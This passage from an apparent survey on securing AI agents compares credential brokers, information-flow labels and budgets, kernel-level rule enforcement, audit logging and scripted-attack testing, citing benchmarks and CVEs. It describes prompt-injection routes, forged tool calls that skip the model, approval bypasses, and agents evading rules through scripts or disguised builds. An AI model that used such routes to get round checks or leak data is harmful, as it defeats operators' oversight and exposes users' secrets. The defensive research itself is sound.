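Sealing reads makes the agent less useful. In Liu's tests, the seal also blocked a legitimate request to display the note. A model that cannot see a salary file cannot summarise it or answer the finance director's questions about it, unless a trusted tool uses the handle to access the file and does that work. Sealed reads therefore suit tasks that move data better than tasks that require the model to reason about it.

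They also assume that the caller has no other copy. The user may have pasted the figures into the conversation, or the model may have read them before anyone classified the file. Liu tested a caller that already knew the text, and both implementations let it send that text to an authorized target. A smaller gap is that HCP offers a separate way to inspect a handle's metadata, which Liu's claim of confidentiality doesn't cover. A title such as "Redundancies in May" could disclose the essential fact.

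#### Credentials

Passwords and API keys are the easiest secrets to seal, because an agent has to use them but never has to read them. Many deployments nevertheless put keys in environment variables or files that the agent can open. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, propose giving them to a broker instead, a separate local program that makes the authenticated request on the agent's behalf:

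1. The agent opens a session, and the broker learns from the operating system which process is calling.
2. The agent requests a narrow capability, for example to send POST requests to one path on `api.example.com` with a stored key.
3. The broker's policy grants the request, refuses it or demands further approval. If it grants the request, the agent receives a handle that works only in this session.
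4. The agent submits the handle with the body of its request, a sequence number, a nonce and a timestamp, which prevent replay.
5. The broker checks the method, host, path, size, headers and format of the body. It rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies.
6. The broker adds the key, sends the request, and removes credentials from the response before returning it.

For SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, the broker runs the command itself. The command must match an approved template, and the remote machine must present the expected cryptographic key. Jin and colleagues decided against letting the agent request signatures made with the login key, because it would be hard to control how the agent used them.

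In tests by Jin and colleagues, two baseline systems revealed an API key in every HTTP trial where a prompt asked for it, and CapSeal revealed it in none. Since the baselines gave the agent the key, this mostly confirms that CapSeal does not. The systems performed equally on the other tests of security and usefulness. None leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorized request, and all completed every legitimate task. Jin and colleagues have yet to show that CapSeal's limits on hosts, paths and commands prevent misuse, because the baselines did equally well without them.

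CapSeal assumes that the broker is honest, that the operating system keeps it separate from the agent, and that the attacker has no administrator access to the machine. It also protects only the credential, so an approved request with a free-text field could still carry the salaries, and the broker would attach a valid key to it. Zhou and Zhang's related system, SUDP, goes a little further by tying the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation. A custodian of the credentials then carries out that operation.

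### Budgets that shrink after a sensitive read

If the model has to see the data, the runtime can restrict what happens afterwards. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every value a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. Their system is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. When a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the proxy computes

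B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's output may ever have. Suppose the salary file may go only to the user's screen, while industry figures from the web may go to the screen or into a message. A summary of both may then go only to the screen, because that is the only destination the two budgets share. The proxy allows a call only if its destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to the arguments.

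An intersection can only remove destinations. Jiang and colleagues use this to prove a property they call non-amplification. If ChainCaps allows a call without a special exception, every source that contributed to the arguments had permission from the start to reach the call's destination. No sequence of summarising, reformatting and merging can add a destination that one of the sources lacked.

Sets of destinations are also more expressive than a scale from "public" to "secret", because they can allow a value in one folder and one web service but nowhere else. Ten independent destinations have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A system that gave each value a single label would need a separate label for each combination, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

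The proxy monitors the text that enters the model's context and the arguments that come out, but it can't determine which text influenced which arguments. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context, narrows it whenever restricted data enters, and applies it to whatever the model writes next. Once the model has read the salary file, even its message about Friday's delivery can be sent only to the screen. This restriction caused wrongful refusals in 45 per cent of a set of hard but legitimate scenarios. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced that to 20 per cent, but a reset is safe only if the model carries nothing over from the earlier task. For necessary exceptions, ChainCaps accepts a signed, single-use token that specifies the destination and the data's history.

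In the main evaluation, five models attempted 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, three times each. Depending on the model, between 25.2 and 67.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without ChainCaps, and between 0 and 4.8 per cent with it. The models completed 96 to 100 per cent of the legitimate tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved indirect injection, scripts that the agent wrote and ran later, or data that passed between shell commands. The proxy can only partly observe such routes.

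### Following each value through the computation

The context budget is coarse because it assumes that anything the model has read can affect anything it outputs. A system can be more precise if it keeps the plan separate from the data and tracks each value individually.

CaMeL takes this approach. According to Liu, it plans the program's steps from the user's request alone, so retrieved data cannot change them, and it attaches capabilities to values to limit where those values may go. If the user asks the office agent to tell the supplier about Friday's delivery, the program has no step that reads the salary file, and the hidden request in the supplier's email cannot add one. This assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and contains enough information to plan the steps. Alice's emailed to-do list is a hard case for such a design.

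Fides, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), has its planner track confidentiality labels (who may receive a value) and integrity labels (whether the value comes from a source the system trusts), and it enforces its policies with deterministic rules. ChainCaps blocked more recorded attacks than a Fides-style baseline (59.5 per cent of the GPT-5.1 traces, against 16.1 per cent). But Jiang and colleagues modelled only the idea of a single label per value, so the comparison is only weak evidence about Fides itself.

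#### AgentFlow

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *AgentFlow*, give a fuller account of how such labels combine. (The system now also goes by the name Agenra.) A label has three parts, ⟨s, C, t⟩. The sensitivity s is one of five levels from Public to TopSecret, C is a set of categories such as salary or contact details, and t records whether the source is trusted. When an operation combines two values, the result has the label

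⟨max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂⟩

If the agent merges the salary file, labeled ⟨Confidential, {Salary}, trusted⟩, with a web page labeled ⟨Public, ∅, untrusted⟩, the result is labeled ⟨Confidential, {Salary}, untrusted⟩. It takes the higher sensitivity and the lower trust of the two inputs. A flow rule can then keep salary data out of external messages, and a path rule can require an anonymising step first.

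The trust part addresses what Shivakumar and colleagues call trust laundering. In their example, a web page contains a fake "verified internal policy" that tells all agents to forward user data to an outside address. One agent reads the page and passes a summary to another, which might treat it as a real directive. AgentFlow's rules keep the untrusted label on the summary, whatever its wording.

AgentFlow lets designated operations remove a category from a label or lower its sensitivity, because labels could otherwise only become stricter. For example, an anonymising tool might remove the "Salary" category. The runtime does not check that the tool does what its specification says, so if the tool leaves the names in, the salaries go out without the "Salary" category.

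On 949 attack cases from AgentDojo, AgentFlow reduced confirmed compromises from 33.0 per cent to none, while the share of user tasks completed rose from 46.7 to 63.3 per cent. On 200 cases from a second benchmark, AgentDyn, compromises fell from 73.5 per cent to none and task completion from 44.5 to 43.5 per cent. The rise on AgentDojo is surprising, given how sharply FORGE's flow policies reduced task completion. All of AgentFlow's cases contain an attack, so part of the gain may come from agents that returned to the user's task after the runtime blocked the attack. The results also depend on which policies are configured, and Shivakumar and colleagues call their findings preliminary and limit them to behaviour visible to those policies.

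#### Below the level of tool calls

Every tracking system must be able to detect when data moves. A shell command can copy, rename and upload a file within a single tool call, so *Tether* traces the low-level requests that programs make to the operating system and translates them into actions such as "copy" and "upload". In the inventory example, it detects the copy, treats the report as sensitive from then on, and denies the later upload.

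*ActPlane* (2026) also works at this level, with labels on processes, files and network connections. A process that reads a file of passwords takes on the file's label and passes it to the files it writes and the programs it starts. These labels show only that information *may* have reached an object. A long-running process that has read one secret will therefore mark much of its later output as sensitive, so these labels can be coarse in the same way as the context budget.

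### The remedies side by side

Each of these systems has its own tasks and policies, so their figures are not comparable. Liu tested several of the simpler remedies on the same workflows, using the original ChainCaps servers and Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which controls a web browser. The tests used scripted calls instead of a model and ran on an isolated network to keep the data from leaving. Liu tested 132 conditions across nine configurations and judged each by the files written and the data that reached a test receiver.

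In the table, "per-call grants" covers HCP and the gateway comparator. "Session budget" covers ChainCaps and a matching budget that Liu added to the comparator. Both HCP and the comparator also ran with pipes and with sealed reads. The first three workflows are legitimate.

| Workflow | No control | Per-call grants | Session budget | Pipes or sealed reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text to a granted destination | Done | Done | Done | Done |
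| Secret to a private file where it is allowed | Done | Done | Refused | Done |
| Unrelated note, after reading the secret | Done | Done | Refused | Done |
| Secret to a granted file or web address where it is not allowed | Leak | Leak | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same secret, already known to the caller | Leak | Leak | Blocked | Leak |
| Secret with a missing or wrong label | Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |
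| Write to a file without a grant | Written | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Per-call grants stop the write to a file that no grant covers, as intended, but against the forbidden copy they are no better than no control at all. Three further browser workflows gave the same results, although ChainCaps was not run on them because it has no browser tool.

After a sensitive read, the session budget blocks every external message regardless of content, so it stops both the known secret and the unrelated note. If the caller had learned the secret elsewhere and read nothing sensitive in this session, the budget would presumably have let the message through.

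The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference between these refusals and ChainCaps's own evaluation, in which agents completed 96 to 100 per cent of legitimate tasks, since Jiang and colleagues saw frequent refusals in their own hard scenarios. Liu found a milder effect on the usual set of 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. With the core of ChainCaps added, the gateway comparator still stopped every attack but refused one workflow, in which the agent read a calendar and then sent a partner an unrelated meeting summary.

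Pipes and sealed reads gave the best results for an agent that only needs to move the secret. They also blocked a write through a revoked handle, a test that did not apply to the other configurations because they have no handles. For an agent that must read the secret, a budget is the safer choice, and running that task in its own session would avoid many of the refusals. HCP and the gateway comparator gave identical results whenever they had the same features, so it matters little here whether one runtime makes the checks or a gateway and a service share them. Because the calls were scripted, the experiment shows which routes each control closes but not how often a model would try them.

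### What rests on the labels

With correct labels, information-flow control can guarantee that data from a restricted source will not reach a forbidden destination by any route the system tracks, unless someone with the authority to release it does so. This guarantee holds regardless of what the model has read or who has persuaded it, and separate checks on each call cannot provide it. It does not cover untracked routes. AgentFlow, for instance, excludes signals carried by the timing or length of messages, and ChainCaps excludes influences hidden inside the model.

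The row of leaks in Liu's table shows how much depends on the labels themselves. ChainCaps reads its budgets from manifests, files in which the operator describes each source and tool. Jiang and colleagues measured what happens when people write them with different amounts of care:

| Manifest | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
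| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests were less safe and less useful, so there was no trade-off between the two. A checklist recovered most of the protection with unusually little effort. By comparison, removing the intersection rule, the most important part of the mechanism, lowered the share of blocked attacks by 17 percentage points in a separate replay test.

A system can guard against missing labels by treating unlabeled data as secret. ChainCaps applies a similar default to unknown tools, using keywords in their names and descriptions to guess which can send or write data. It flagged every such tool in the paper's collection, but also many harmless ones. An operator who treated unlabeled data as secret would face more refusals until someone labeled the harmless files.

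Defaults don't help with a wrong label, because a salary file marked "public" looks exactly like a file that is public. Formal checking doesn't help either. AgentFlow's verifier, which examines a policy before deployment, found all 12 unsafe policies that its developers had planted. It can show that no permitted flow takes salary data to an outside address. But if someone adds a column of bonuses to a table without changing the table's label, the policy still passes, and the agent may send the bonuses to the supplier.

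## Covering every route and recording every refusal

Grants, approvals and labels cannot prevent an effect that happens by a route no component checks. Complete mediation requires a check on every route, and the check must finish before the effect occurs. To test for it, a tester starts with the effect and works backwards to everything that could cause it. In the calendar example, the secret could reach the outsider through `send_message`, a shell command, a script that the agent writes now and runs later, or the code of any connected MCP server.

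A check on every route still depends on other parts of the system. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the guarantee depends on it, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. A smaller TCB is better because it has less code to examine and fewer places where a mistake could break the guarantee.

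### What HCP takes on trust

Liu limits HCP's claims to a list of "controlled entrances". These are tool calls, access to handles, transfers through pipes, the HTTP and approval paths, and the listing of tools where a deployment restricts it. Behind these entrances, the TCB contains HCP's own policy engine, grant store, data vault, task machinery and log. It also contains parts that HCP cannot check for itself:

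| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The host identifies the caller correctly | An attacker acts under another person's name, and that person's grants satisfy the predicate |
| The approval channel reports what the user decided | The runtime accepts a "yes" that nobody gave, although the call still needs a grant |
| The adapter resolves the resource that the tool will open | The runtime checks note A and the tool opens note B |
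| The adapter declares its required scopes, effects and accepted data correctly | A tool that sends data may run without approval, or receive data it should not have |
| No code in the runtime's process is hostile | That code can call internal functions or change HCP's shared state, so none of the eight invariants is reliable |

A hostile adapter does far more damage than a false approval. HCP runs adapters in its own process and gives them a reference to the runtime when it calls them, so a hostile one could bypass every check. Liu declines to call these adapters "partially trusted" because the term would obscure how much depends on them. A developer could move each adapter into a separate process that exchanges only simple messages with the runtime. The adapter could then no longer alter grants, but the runtime would still rely on it to identify the resource.

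An adapter can also break these assumptions by mistake, as happened with two flaws in the ready-made tools for Strands Agents, an open-source framework from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) describes one of them, which affected three tools that store an agent's memories. The tools separated customers' memories only by a `namespace` field, which the model could set. The text that selected the customer therefore came from the model, which an attacker can influence. I3 is meant to prevent this failure. A safe adapter would derive the namespace from the authenticated caller.

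AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* describes a shell tool that asked a human operator to approve each command. The model could set an argument that turned off this approval request, so an instruction in a web page could lead the tool to run commands that nobody had approved. In Liu's predicate, no argument of the call can change whether an operation needs approval.

### Tool calls without a model

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of flaws they named CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), the flaws affected agent software from all three companies. The software ran data formatted as a tool call without verifying that it came from a legitimate model turn. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so neither the system prompt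 nor the content filters could prevent the call.

The three cases had different preconditions. In Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosted agent service, the attacker had to be an authenticated user. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), such a user could submit a request that already contained a tool call, and the service could run it without consulting the model. The attacker could run only the tools that the operator had configured for that agent. AWS now rejects these requests before they reach the agent, and customers don't have to do anything.

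The fix covers only the hosted service. On 5 August, The Hacker News found a similar shortcut still in the open-source Strands code, which the researchers say AgentCore's runtime is built on. Someone had warned about the shortcut in April and proposed removing it, but the project did not adopt the change. An application built on Strands is exposed only if it lets untrusted callers submit structured messages or otherwise place a tool call in the conversation. Strands also has a narrower path that resumes an interrupted call from a message the agent stored itself. This path is safer as long as callers cannot write to that store.

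A flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit let an attacker who could insert events into a session's history forge a user's confirmation, according to *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The kit did not check whether the tool was registered to that agent, whether the tool required confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched the original call. HCP's request digest performs the last of these checks. Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and addressed it in version 2.5.0.

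In Vercel's case, the attacker needed untrusted code, such as a malicious software dependency, already running inside a sandbox, which is meant to restrict what a program can reach. A relay in the sandbox let the coding agent use tools on the host machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains that the relay accepted any process whose command line contained the path of an allowed helper script. Untrusted code could therefore use the host's tools, including those that looked up secrets or deployed software. The corrected relay accepts a request only if it matches the name and input of a tool call that the model was observed to make. Each match works once and expires quickly.

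#### Would the invariants have helped?

A grant check immediately before execution would apply to a forged call just as it does to a real one, because the grant predicate does not depend on how the call came about. The safeguards that CoreBreak bypassed were attached to the model's turn, and the attacker reached the tool by a route that skipped that turn.

Grants would not have been enough in Vercel's case. If the runtime wrongly identifies untrusted code as the agent, it will allow every call within the agent's grant. The relay first has to tell the two callers apart, as I4 requires, and a path in a command line is poor evidence of identity. Vercel's correction provides better evidence, but it shows only that the model made the call, which it may have done because of an injected instruction. The host still has to check whether the call is authorized.

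### Starting a local server

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from a configuration file, as in the Cursor case. OX Security reported in April 2026 that starting a server can therefore run a command. Anthropic replied that this needs the user's permission.

The finding and the reply are compatible. The host has to run some command to start a local server, so the protocol can't simply forbid it, and a user who knowingly installs a server has agreed to run its code. But the reply makes the user's permission the main safeguard, and the two Cursor flaws show how that can fail: a command can change after the user approves it, or run without the user ever seeing it.

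The remedy is to treat starting a server as a protected effect in its own right. The host would pin the command and also require a grant specifying who may add servers and which programs they may run. An employee's approval would then not be enough to run an unknown command.

The server also needs limits once it is running. Unless somebody restricts it, a local program usually has the same access to files and the network as the user who started it. A notes server needs only one folder and perhaps one network address. Running it in a sandbox with only that access would contain both a harmful startup command and a tool that becomes malicious after approval, like the wallpaper program that uploaded financial documents. Vercel's flaw shows that the sandbox's connections to the outside need to be secured as carefully as the sandbox itself, because the untrusted code there could use the relay to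 act outside the sandbox without escaping it.

### Effects inside a running tool

Suppose a project's rules forbid an agent from committing code before the tests pass. The agent writes a script that contains the commit command, and a few steps later it runs the script under the name of an ordinary build. A check on tool calls receives one request to write a file and another to run a build. Neither looks like a commit, but the second starts a subprocess that commits the code.

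*ActPlane* enforces such rules in the operating system's kernel, where the commit is visible however the agent starts it. Its rules can match program starts and operations on files or network connections, and they can depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can stop a commit unless the test command has succeeded since the last change to the source code. A rule has one of three effects. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process after the operation, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. "Kill" is a poor choice for preventing disclosure, since the data may already have left.

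ActPlane's trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the enforcement code in the kernel and the rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can later add stricter rules but cannot weaken the ones it inherited. The paper excludes the rule compiler from the TCB on the grounds that its errors affect only the agent's own rules. This seems optimistic, because the same compiler also compiles the rules loaded before the agent starts, and an error there could weaken them.

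#### The benchmark

To test indirect routes, the researchers took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects and had a coding agent write five sequences of actions for each. Two sequences complied with the rule, and one of those was made to look like a violation. The other three broke it through an ordinary tool call, a script written earlier, or a file that appeared harmless. In each of the 190 runs, the tested agent could continue for up to five steps after the recorded sequence, and a language model judged the outcome.

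A run with a violation counted as correct if the system detected the violation and the agent then complied. A compliant run counted as correct if the system let the agent finish.

| System | How it checks | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs wrongly disrupted (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A language model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching | Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
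| Fides | Data labels at the level of tools | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel events | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | Kernel events | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The first three systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations and compliant runs, but their scores fell almost to zero when a harmless-looking file hid the violation. Overall, they detected 34 to 40 per cent of violations, while ActPlane detected 77 per cent. With a second model as agent and judge, ActPlane again scored highest, at 77.4 per cent.

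The final column partly reflects whether agents accept correction, so it should not be read as a measure of security. ActPlane detected almost as many violations without explanations (75 per cent) as with them, but the agents then complied in only 31 per cent of those cases, compared with 98 per cent when they received an explanation. Much of the difference between the two versions therefore comes from the agents' compliance, and an agent under an attacker's influence may be less cooperative. Some violations are also detected but not prevented, because a "notify" rule lets the action continue. When the researchers translated a larger set of 607 project rules, two thirds of the resulting clauses had only the "notify" effect.

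ActPlane still missed nearly a quarter of the violations, often because a language model had translated the written rule too narrowly. After one round of revision, detection rose to 94.7 per cent. That figure is probably too favourable, because the model revised the rules using evidence from the same runs in which ActPlane had missed violations.

A separate test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that could only be completed by doing something unsafe, such as disclosing credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, using rules that a model had written from the task description alone. The kernel rules did not cover the other 28, where the harm was in the text of a message or file, or happened inside another service, for instance when the agent uploaded a file to it. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks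 that had been safe without it.

### What each layer can observe

A deployment can place its checks at the tool call, in a gateway, around a process or in the operating system. These locations differ mainly in what information is available to the check.

| Place of the check | Can observe | Usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call, inside the runtime | The caller, tool, arguments, grants and approvals | What the tool does once it is running |
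| Gateway | Requests from every agent that connects through it | Local tools, direct connections, and the object behind a remote label |
| Process sandbox | A process's attempts to reach files, programs and network addresses | The user, the task and the reason for the attempt |
| Operating-system rules, as in ActPlane | Program starts, file operations and connections, including those of subprocesses, and their order | The contents of files and the effects inside a remote service |

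Lower layers cover more routes but have less information about what an action means. When an agent sends an email, the kernel can record the connection to the mail server. That connection is normally encrypted, so the record doesn't show whether the recipient is a colleague or the outsider. The runtime can compare the recipient with the grant before it sends the message, but it can't detect a script that contacts the mail server directly.

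A sandbox and a runtime check can be combined so that each covers the other's weakness. The sandbox can refuse every connection to the mail server except the one from the messaging tool, and the runtime can check the recipient of every call to that tool. Neither alone provides complete mediation for email, but together they come close, provided that no other permitted connection can carry a message. The sandbox's configuration becomes part of the TCB, because one forgotten network address would reopen a route around the runtime's check.

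Some rules don't fit any of these places well. *ActPlane* includes a study of 1,361 rules that 64 popular software projects had written for their coding agents. Operating-system events were enough to enforce 45 per cent of them. Another 38 per cent required somebody to inspect file contents, and 17 per cent concerned reasoning, communication or style. Many of the enforceable rules used phrases like "the full test suite", so somebody first had to find out which command that meant in the project.

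A rule against running a specific command, such as Git (the usual program for committing code), can also miss another program that does the same work. ActPlane would still detect that program's file writes and network connections, so a rule about the protected files or addresses is harder to avoid than one about a command's name.

### Evidence for each refusal

Invariant I7 requires the runtime to record every refusal. Operators need these records afterwards to find out who tried to do what and which rule stopped them. Logging doesn't directly affect whether attacks succeed. When Liu removed it from HCP, all 18 scripted attacks still failed and all 25 legitimate workflows still completed. A broken log is therefore easy to overlook, and Liu scores the evidence separately from the effects.

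The record needs the caller, operation, resource, decision and reason, plus an identifier that links it to the attempt. Some refusals happen before all of these are known. If a request's headers and body name different tools, for example, the runtime may reject it before identifying the caller. The record must then state that the identity was unavailable, and give the decision, the reason and, if known, the method. A fixed placeholder such as "user" is not an acceptable identity, because it would make an unknown caller look like a known one.

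HCP's new refusal records leave out approval strings, access tokens and protected content. Otherwise, anyone with access to the log could get the data that the runtime had refused to release, and the log would become another route that needed mediation.

#### Why the record must belong to the current attempt

Suppose a user approves the deletion of three draft files, and the runtime deletes them and records the decision. An attacker then replays the approval, and the runtime refuses it but records nothing. An investigator who searches for the approval finds one complete entry that correctly lists the caller, the operation, the files and the decision to allow the call. The log contains no evidence of the second attempt.

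An old refusal can mislead in the same way. If the runtime recorded a refusal when Petra tried to open Mara's note yesterday, that entry doesn't show what happened to today's attempt, which may have succeeded or never reached the check. Matching refusals to attempts by time is unreliable when many requests arrive together, because a refusal and a permitted call can occur in the same millisecond.

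HCP gives each attempt its own identifier when it arrives, and every event the attempt causes carries that identifier, even when several requests run at once. If an approval fails, HCP records the failure under that attempt's identifier, along with the specific cause, such as an expired or reused string. The record of the original approved call cannot replace this record.

HCP and the gateway comparator left sufficient evidence for all 18 attacks, while a configuration with ordinary connection controls did so for 14. The comparator kept complete records for all 25 legitimate workflows. HCP did so for 21, because it does not write a detailed authorization record for routine protocol exchanges that succeed. This omission is reasonable for I7, which concerns refusals, but an operator who has to account for every permitted action would need more complete records.

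#### Durable and tamper-evident records

HCP keeps its log only in the memory of the running process, which Liu considers useful for evaluation but inadequate for secure storage. The entries disappear when the process stops, so an attacker who can crash the runtime can erase the evidence even without being able to edit it. A deployment should write each record to permanent storage, preferably on another machine, before it returns the refusal to the caller. It also needs a rule for what to do when that storage is unavailable. Refusing all calls would keep the record complete but would let a storage failure stop the agent.

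The log isn't tamper-evident either, since hostile code in the same process could change or delete an entry without leaving a trace. A signature on each record, as in Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, reveals a changed entry but does not by itself reveal a missing one. A common remedy is to chain the records with hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing or removing an early record alters every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the operator has to send the latest hash regularly to a place that the runtime cannot alter. Entries added since the last copy can still be manipulated. The chain also preserves false records, so it offers no protection if the attacker already controls the process that writes them.

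Even a durable and complete log contains only the attempts that reached a check. If the agent's script contacts the mail server directly, it bypasses the runtime's check and no refusal is recorded. An operator who sees no refusals for a week can't tell from the runtime's log alone whether nobody tried to send the secret or somebody found another way to send it. Comparing the log with the operating system's record of network connections can help, because a connection to the mail server without a matching tool call points to a route the runtime doesn't cover.

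## Testing a runtime with scripted violations

Testing a security invariant requires a forbidden call, and real models don't reliably propose one. Suppose a tester plants an instruction in a tool description telling the model to send a secret to an outsider, and the outsider never receives it. The runtime may have refused the call, or the model may never have proposed it, and only a refusal is evidence about the runtime.

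Liu removes this ambiguity by replacing the model with a fixed controller, a short program that issues a predetermined sequence of calls. It behaves like a model fully controlled by an attacker. An observer separate from the runtime then checks the test environment to see whether a file changed or a message arrived. The same calls can go through several runtimes, so any difference in outcome comes from the runtimes.

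The observer has to be separate because a runtime's own report can be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, used the same method to study what a runtime should do when an outside service fails. They sent scripted requests to simulated suppliers and kept a ledger of every effect the suppliers produced. In one group of tests, a supplier carried out the request but its reply got lost. A runtime that then tried the next supplier reported success in all 50 variants, but the ledger showed that two suppliers had acted each time.

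Checking a ledger is also more reliable than checking the final state. If an agent sends the secret and then deletes the message from the sent folder, the mailbox may look untouched.

Scripted calls show what a runtime permits, but not how often a real agent would attempt it. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) split protected records into fragments so that no single message contained a whole record, and used a fixed proposal to send the assembled record. Checking each message on its own let through 413 of 480 prohibited sends (86 per cent), while checking the combined messages let through none. Under both checks, 459 of 480 authorized deliveries succeeded. When live models wrote the messages and assembled the record themselves, they produced the prohibited record in only 3 of 60 pairs. The fixed proposals exposed a real flaw in the first check, but the 86 per cent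 doesn't measure how often that flaw would matter in use.

### The corpus and the five configurations

The November 2026 revision of Liu's paper tests runtimes with 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. The first version, from June, had ten attacks in five classes:

- instructions hidden in a tool's description
- use of a server's authority to reach another person's data
- broad approvals that stand in for missing grants
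- misuse of stored data through handles and pipes
- protocol messages sent before initialization or under the wrong version

The June benchmark consisted almost entirely of attacks, so a runtime that refused everything would have scored nearly as well as HCP. Such a runtime would fail the legitimate workflows added since then, such as Jonas's delegated read of Mara's note. The last class of attack also shows that a corpus must be kept up to date, because MCP dropped its initialization step a month after the June version appeared.

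Liu ran the scripts through five configurations:

1. The connection-only runtime connects the tools and runs what it receives. It treats descriptions as guidance and lets one broad approval cover everything.
2. The connection controls add measures that a careful team might put around MCP without building a grant system. They scan descriptions for suspicious wording, ask for confirmation of each call, check identity and ownership, and validate protocol messages.
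3. The third configuration has the same controls, but the simulated user declines every approval.
4. HCP enforces the eight invariants.
5. The gateway comparator enforces the same eight.

In the calendar example, the script makes the `send_message` call that a model persuaded by the planted instruction would make. The connection-only runtime sends the message. The connection controls flag the suspicious description, but their warning is only advisory, so the call proceeds if the user approves it and is blocked if the user declines. HCP and the comparator refuse the call whatever the user clicks, because no grant matches it.

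The configurations rank differently on Jonas's read. The connection-only runtime opens the note because it doesn't check who owns it. The connection controls block the read because Jonas doesn't own the note, however the user answers a dialog. HCP and the comparator find Jonas's grant and open the note.

| Configuration | Secret to the outsider | Jonas's delegated read | Attacks that succeeded (of 18) | Legitimate workflows completed (of 25) |
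|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection-only | Sent | Allowed | 18 | Nothing is refused |
| Connection controls | Sent | Refused | 11 | 24 |
| Connection controls, every approval declined | Stopped | Refused | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | Stopped | Allowed | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway comparator | Stopped | Allowed | 0 | 25 |

Declining every approval reduced the successful attacks from 11 to 3 but also made ten more workflows fail, evidently because they needed confirmation. The three remaining attacks did not depend on an approval. A user who reads each dialog carefully would presumably do better than one who always declines, but could not make Jonas's read succeed or stop those three attacks.

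The ownership rule failed one of 25 legitimate workflows, the delegated read. If Liu had left that test out, the rule would have looked as usable as grant matching. The totals depend on which cases someone thought to include, so a percentage calculated from them would mean little.

### Scoring the outcome

Liu's scoring rules separate three outcomes that a simple pass or fail would combine.

An attack succeeds if the observer finds the forbidden effect, even if the runtime returned an error, displayed a warning or reported a refusal. For example, if the connection controls flag a suspicious description but the secret still goes out, the attack counts as a success.

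A violation counts as prevented only if it has no effect and the runtime produces a control outcome that explains why, such as a refusal for lack of a grant. HCP's refusals carry reason codes for this purpose, which distinguish a missing grant from, for example, an expired grant, the wrong resource or a missing approval. If a test checked only that there was no effect, a runtime that crashed on every call would get a perfect security score. A typo in the test script could also be counted as prevention, since a call to a tool that doesn't exist can't do any harm.

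If the setup for an attack fails, the run is inconclusive. For example, an attack that replays an old approval needs a genuine approval to copy. The configuration that declines every approval never produces one, so a failed replay in that configuration is not evidence that the runtime can recognise replays. A result of "3 of 18 succeeded" therefore does not mean that the runtime prevented the other 15, which may include inconclusive runs.

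Liu scores the audit record separately. In one attack on the connection controls, a caller presented a revoked handle. The caller got no data back, so the attack failed, but the log contained no adequate record of the attempt. An investigator would not have learned that anybody had tried to read the data.

The two scores can also differ in the opposite direction. The connection controls left sufficient evidence for 14 attacks, although only seven of the 18 failed, so at least seven attacks succeeded and were well recorded. Those records help an investigator afterwards, but a tester who measured protection by counting complete log entries would overestimate it.

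#### Pairing each refusal with a permission

Separate totals for attacks and legitimate tasks can conceal a runtime that doesn't distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues propose scoring them in pairs. Each pair consists of a prohibited use and an authorized use that the task requires, and its score is

C = (1 − D) × A

D is 1 if the prohibited use took place, and A is 1 if the authorized use took place. The pair scores 1 only if the runtime stopped the prohibited use and completed the authorized one.

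Suppose a runtime refuses everything in five scenarios and allows everything in five others. It stops half of the prohibited uses and completes half of the authorized ones, but every pair scores 0 because the runtime never distinguishes the prohibited use from the authorized one in the same scenario.

This happened in one of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A review that recognised only the type of data, such as an access code, withheld most of the values it should have. But it got no pairs right, because it also withheld the value of the same type that the task needed. When the system identified the particular value and enforced its permission with ordinary code, about 99 per cent of pairs were correct. The disclosure score counted only verbatim copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase of the protected value.

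Pairing would not change Liu's results for HCP and the comparator, which made no errors of either kind. It would be more informative for the configurations in between, and for a larger corpus on which no runtime is perfect.

### Scoring by effects compared with reading transcripts

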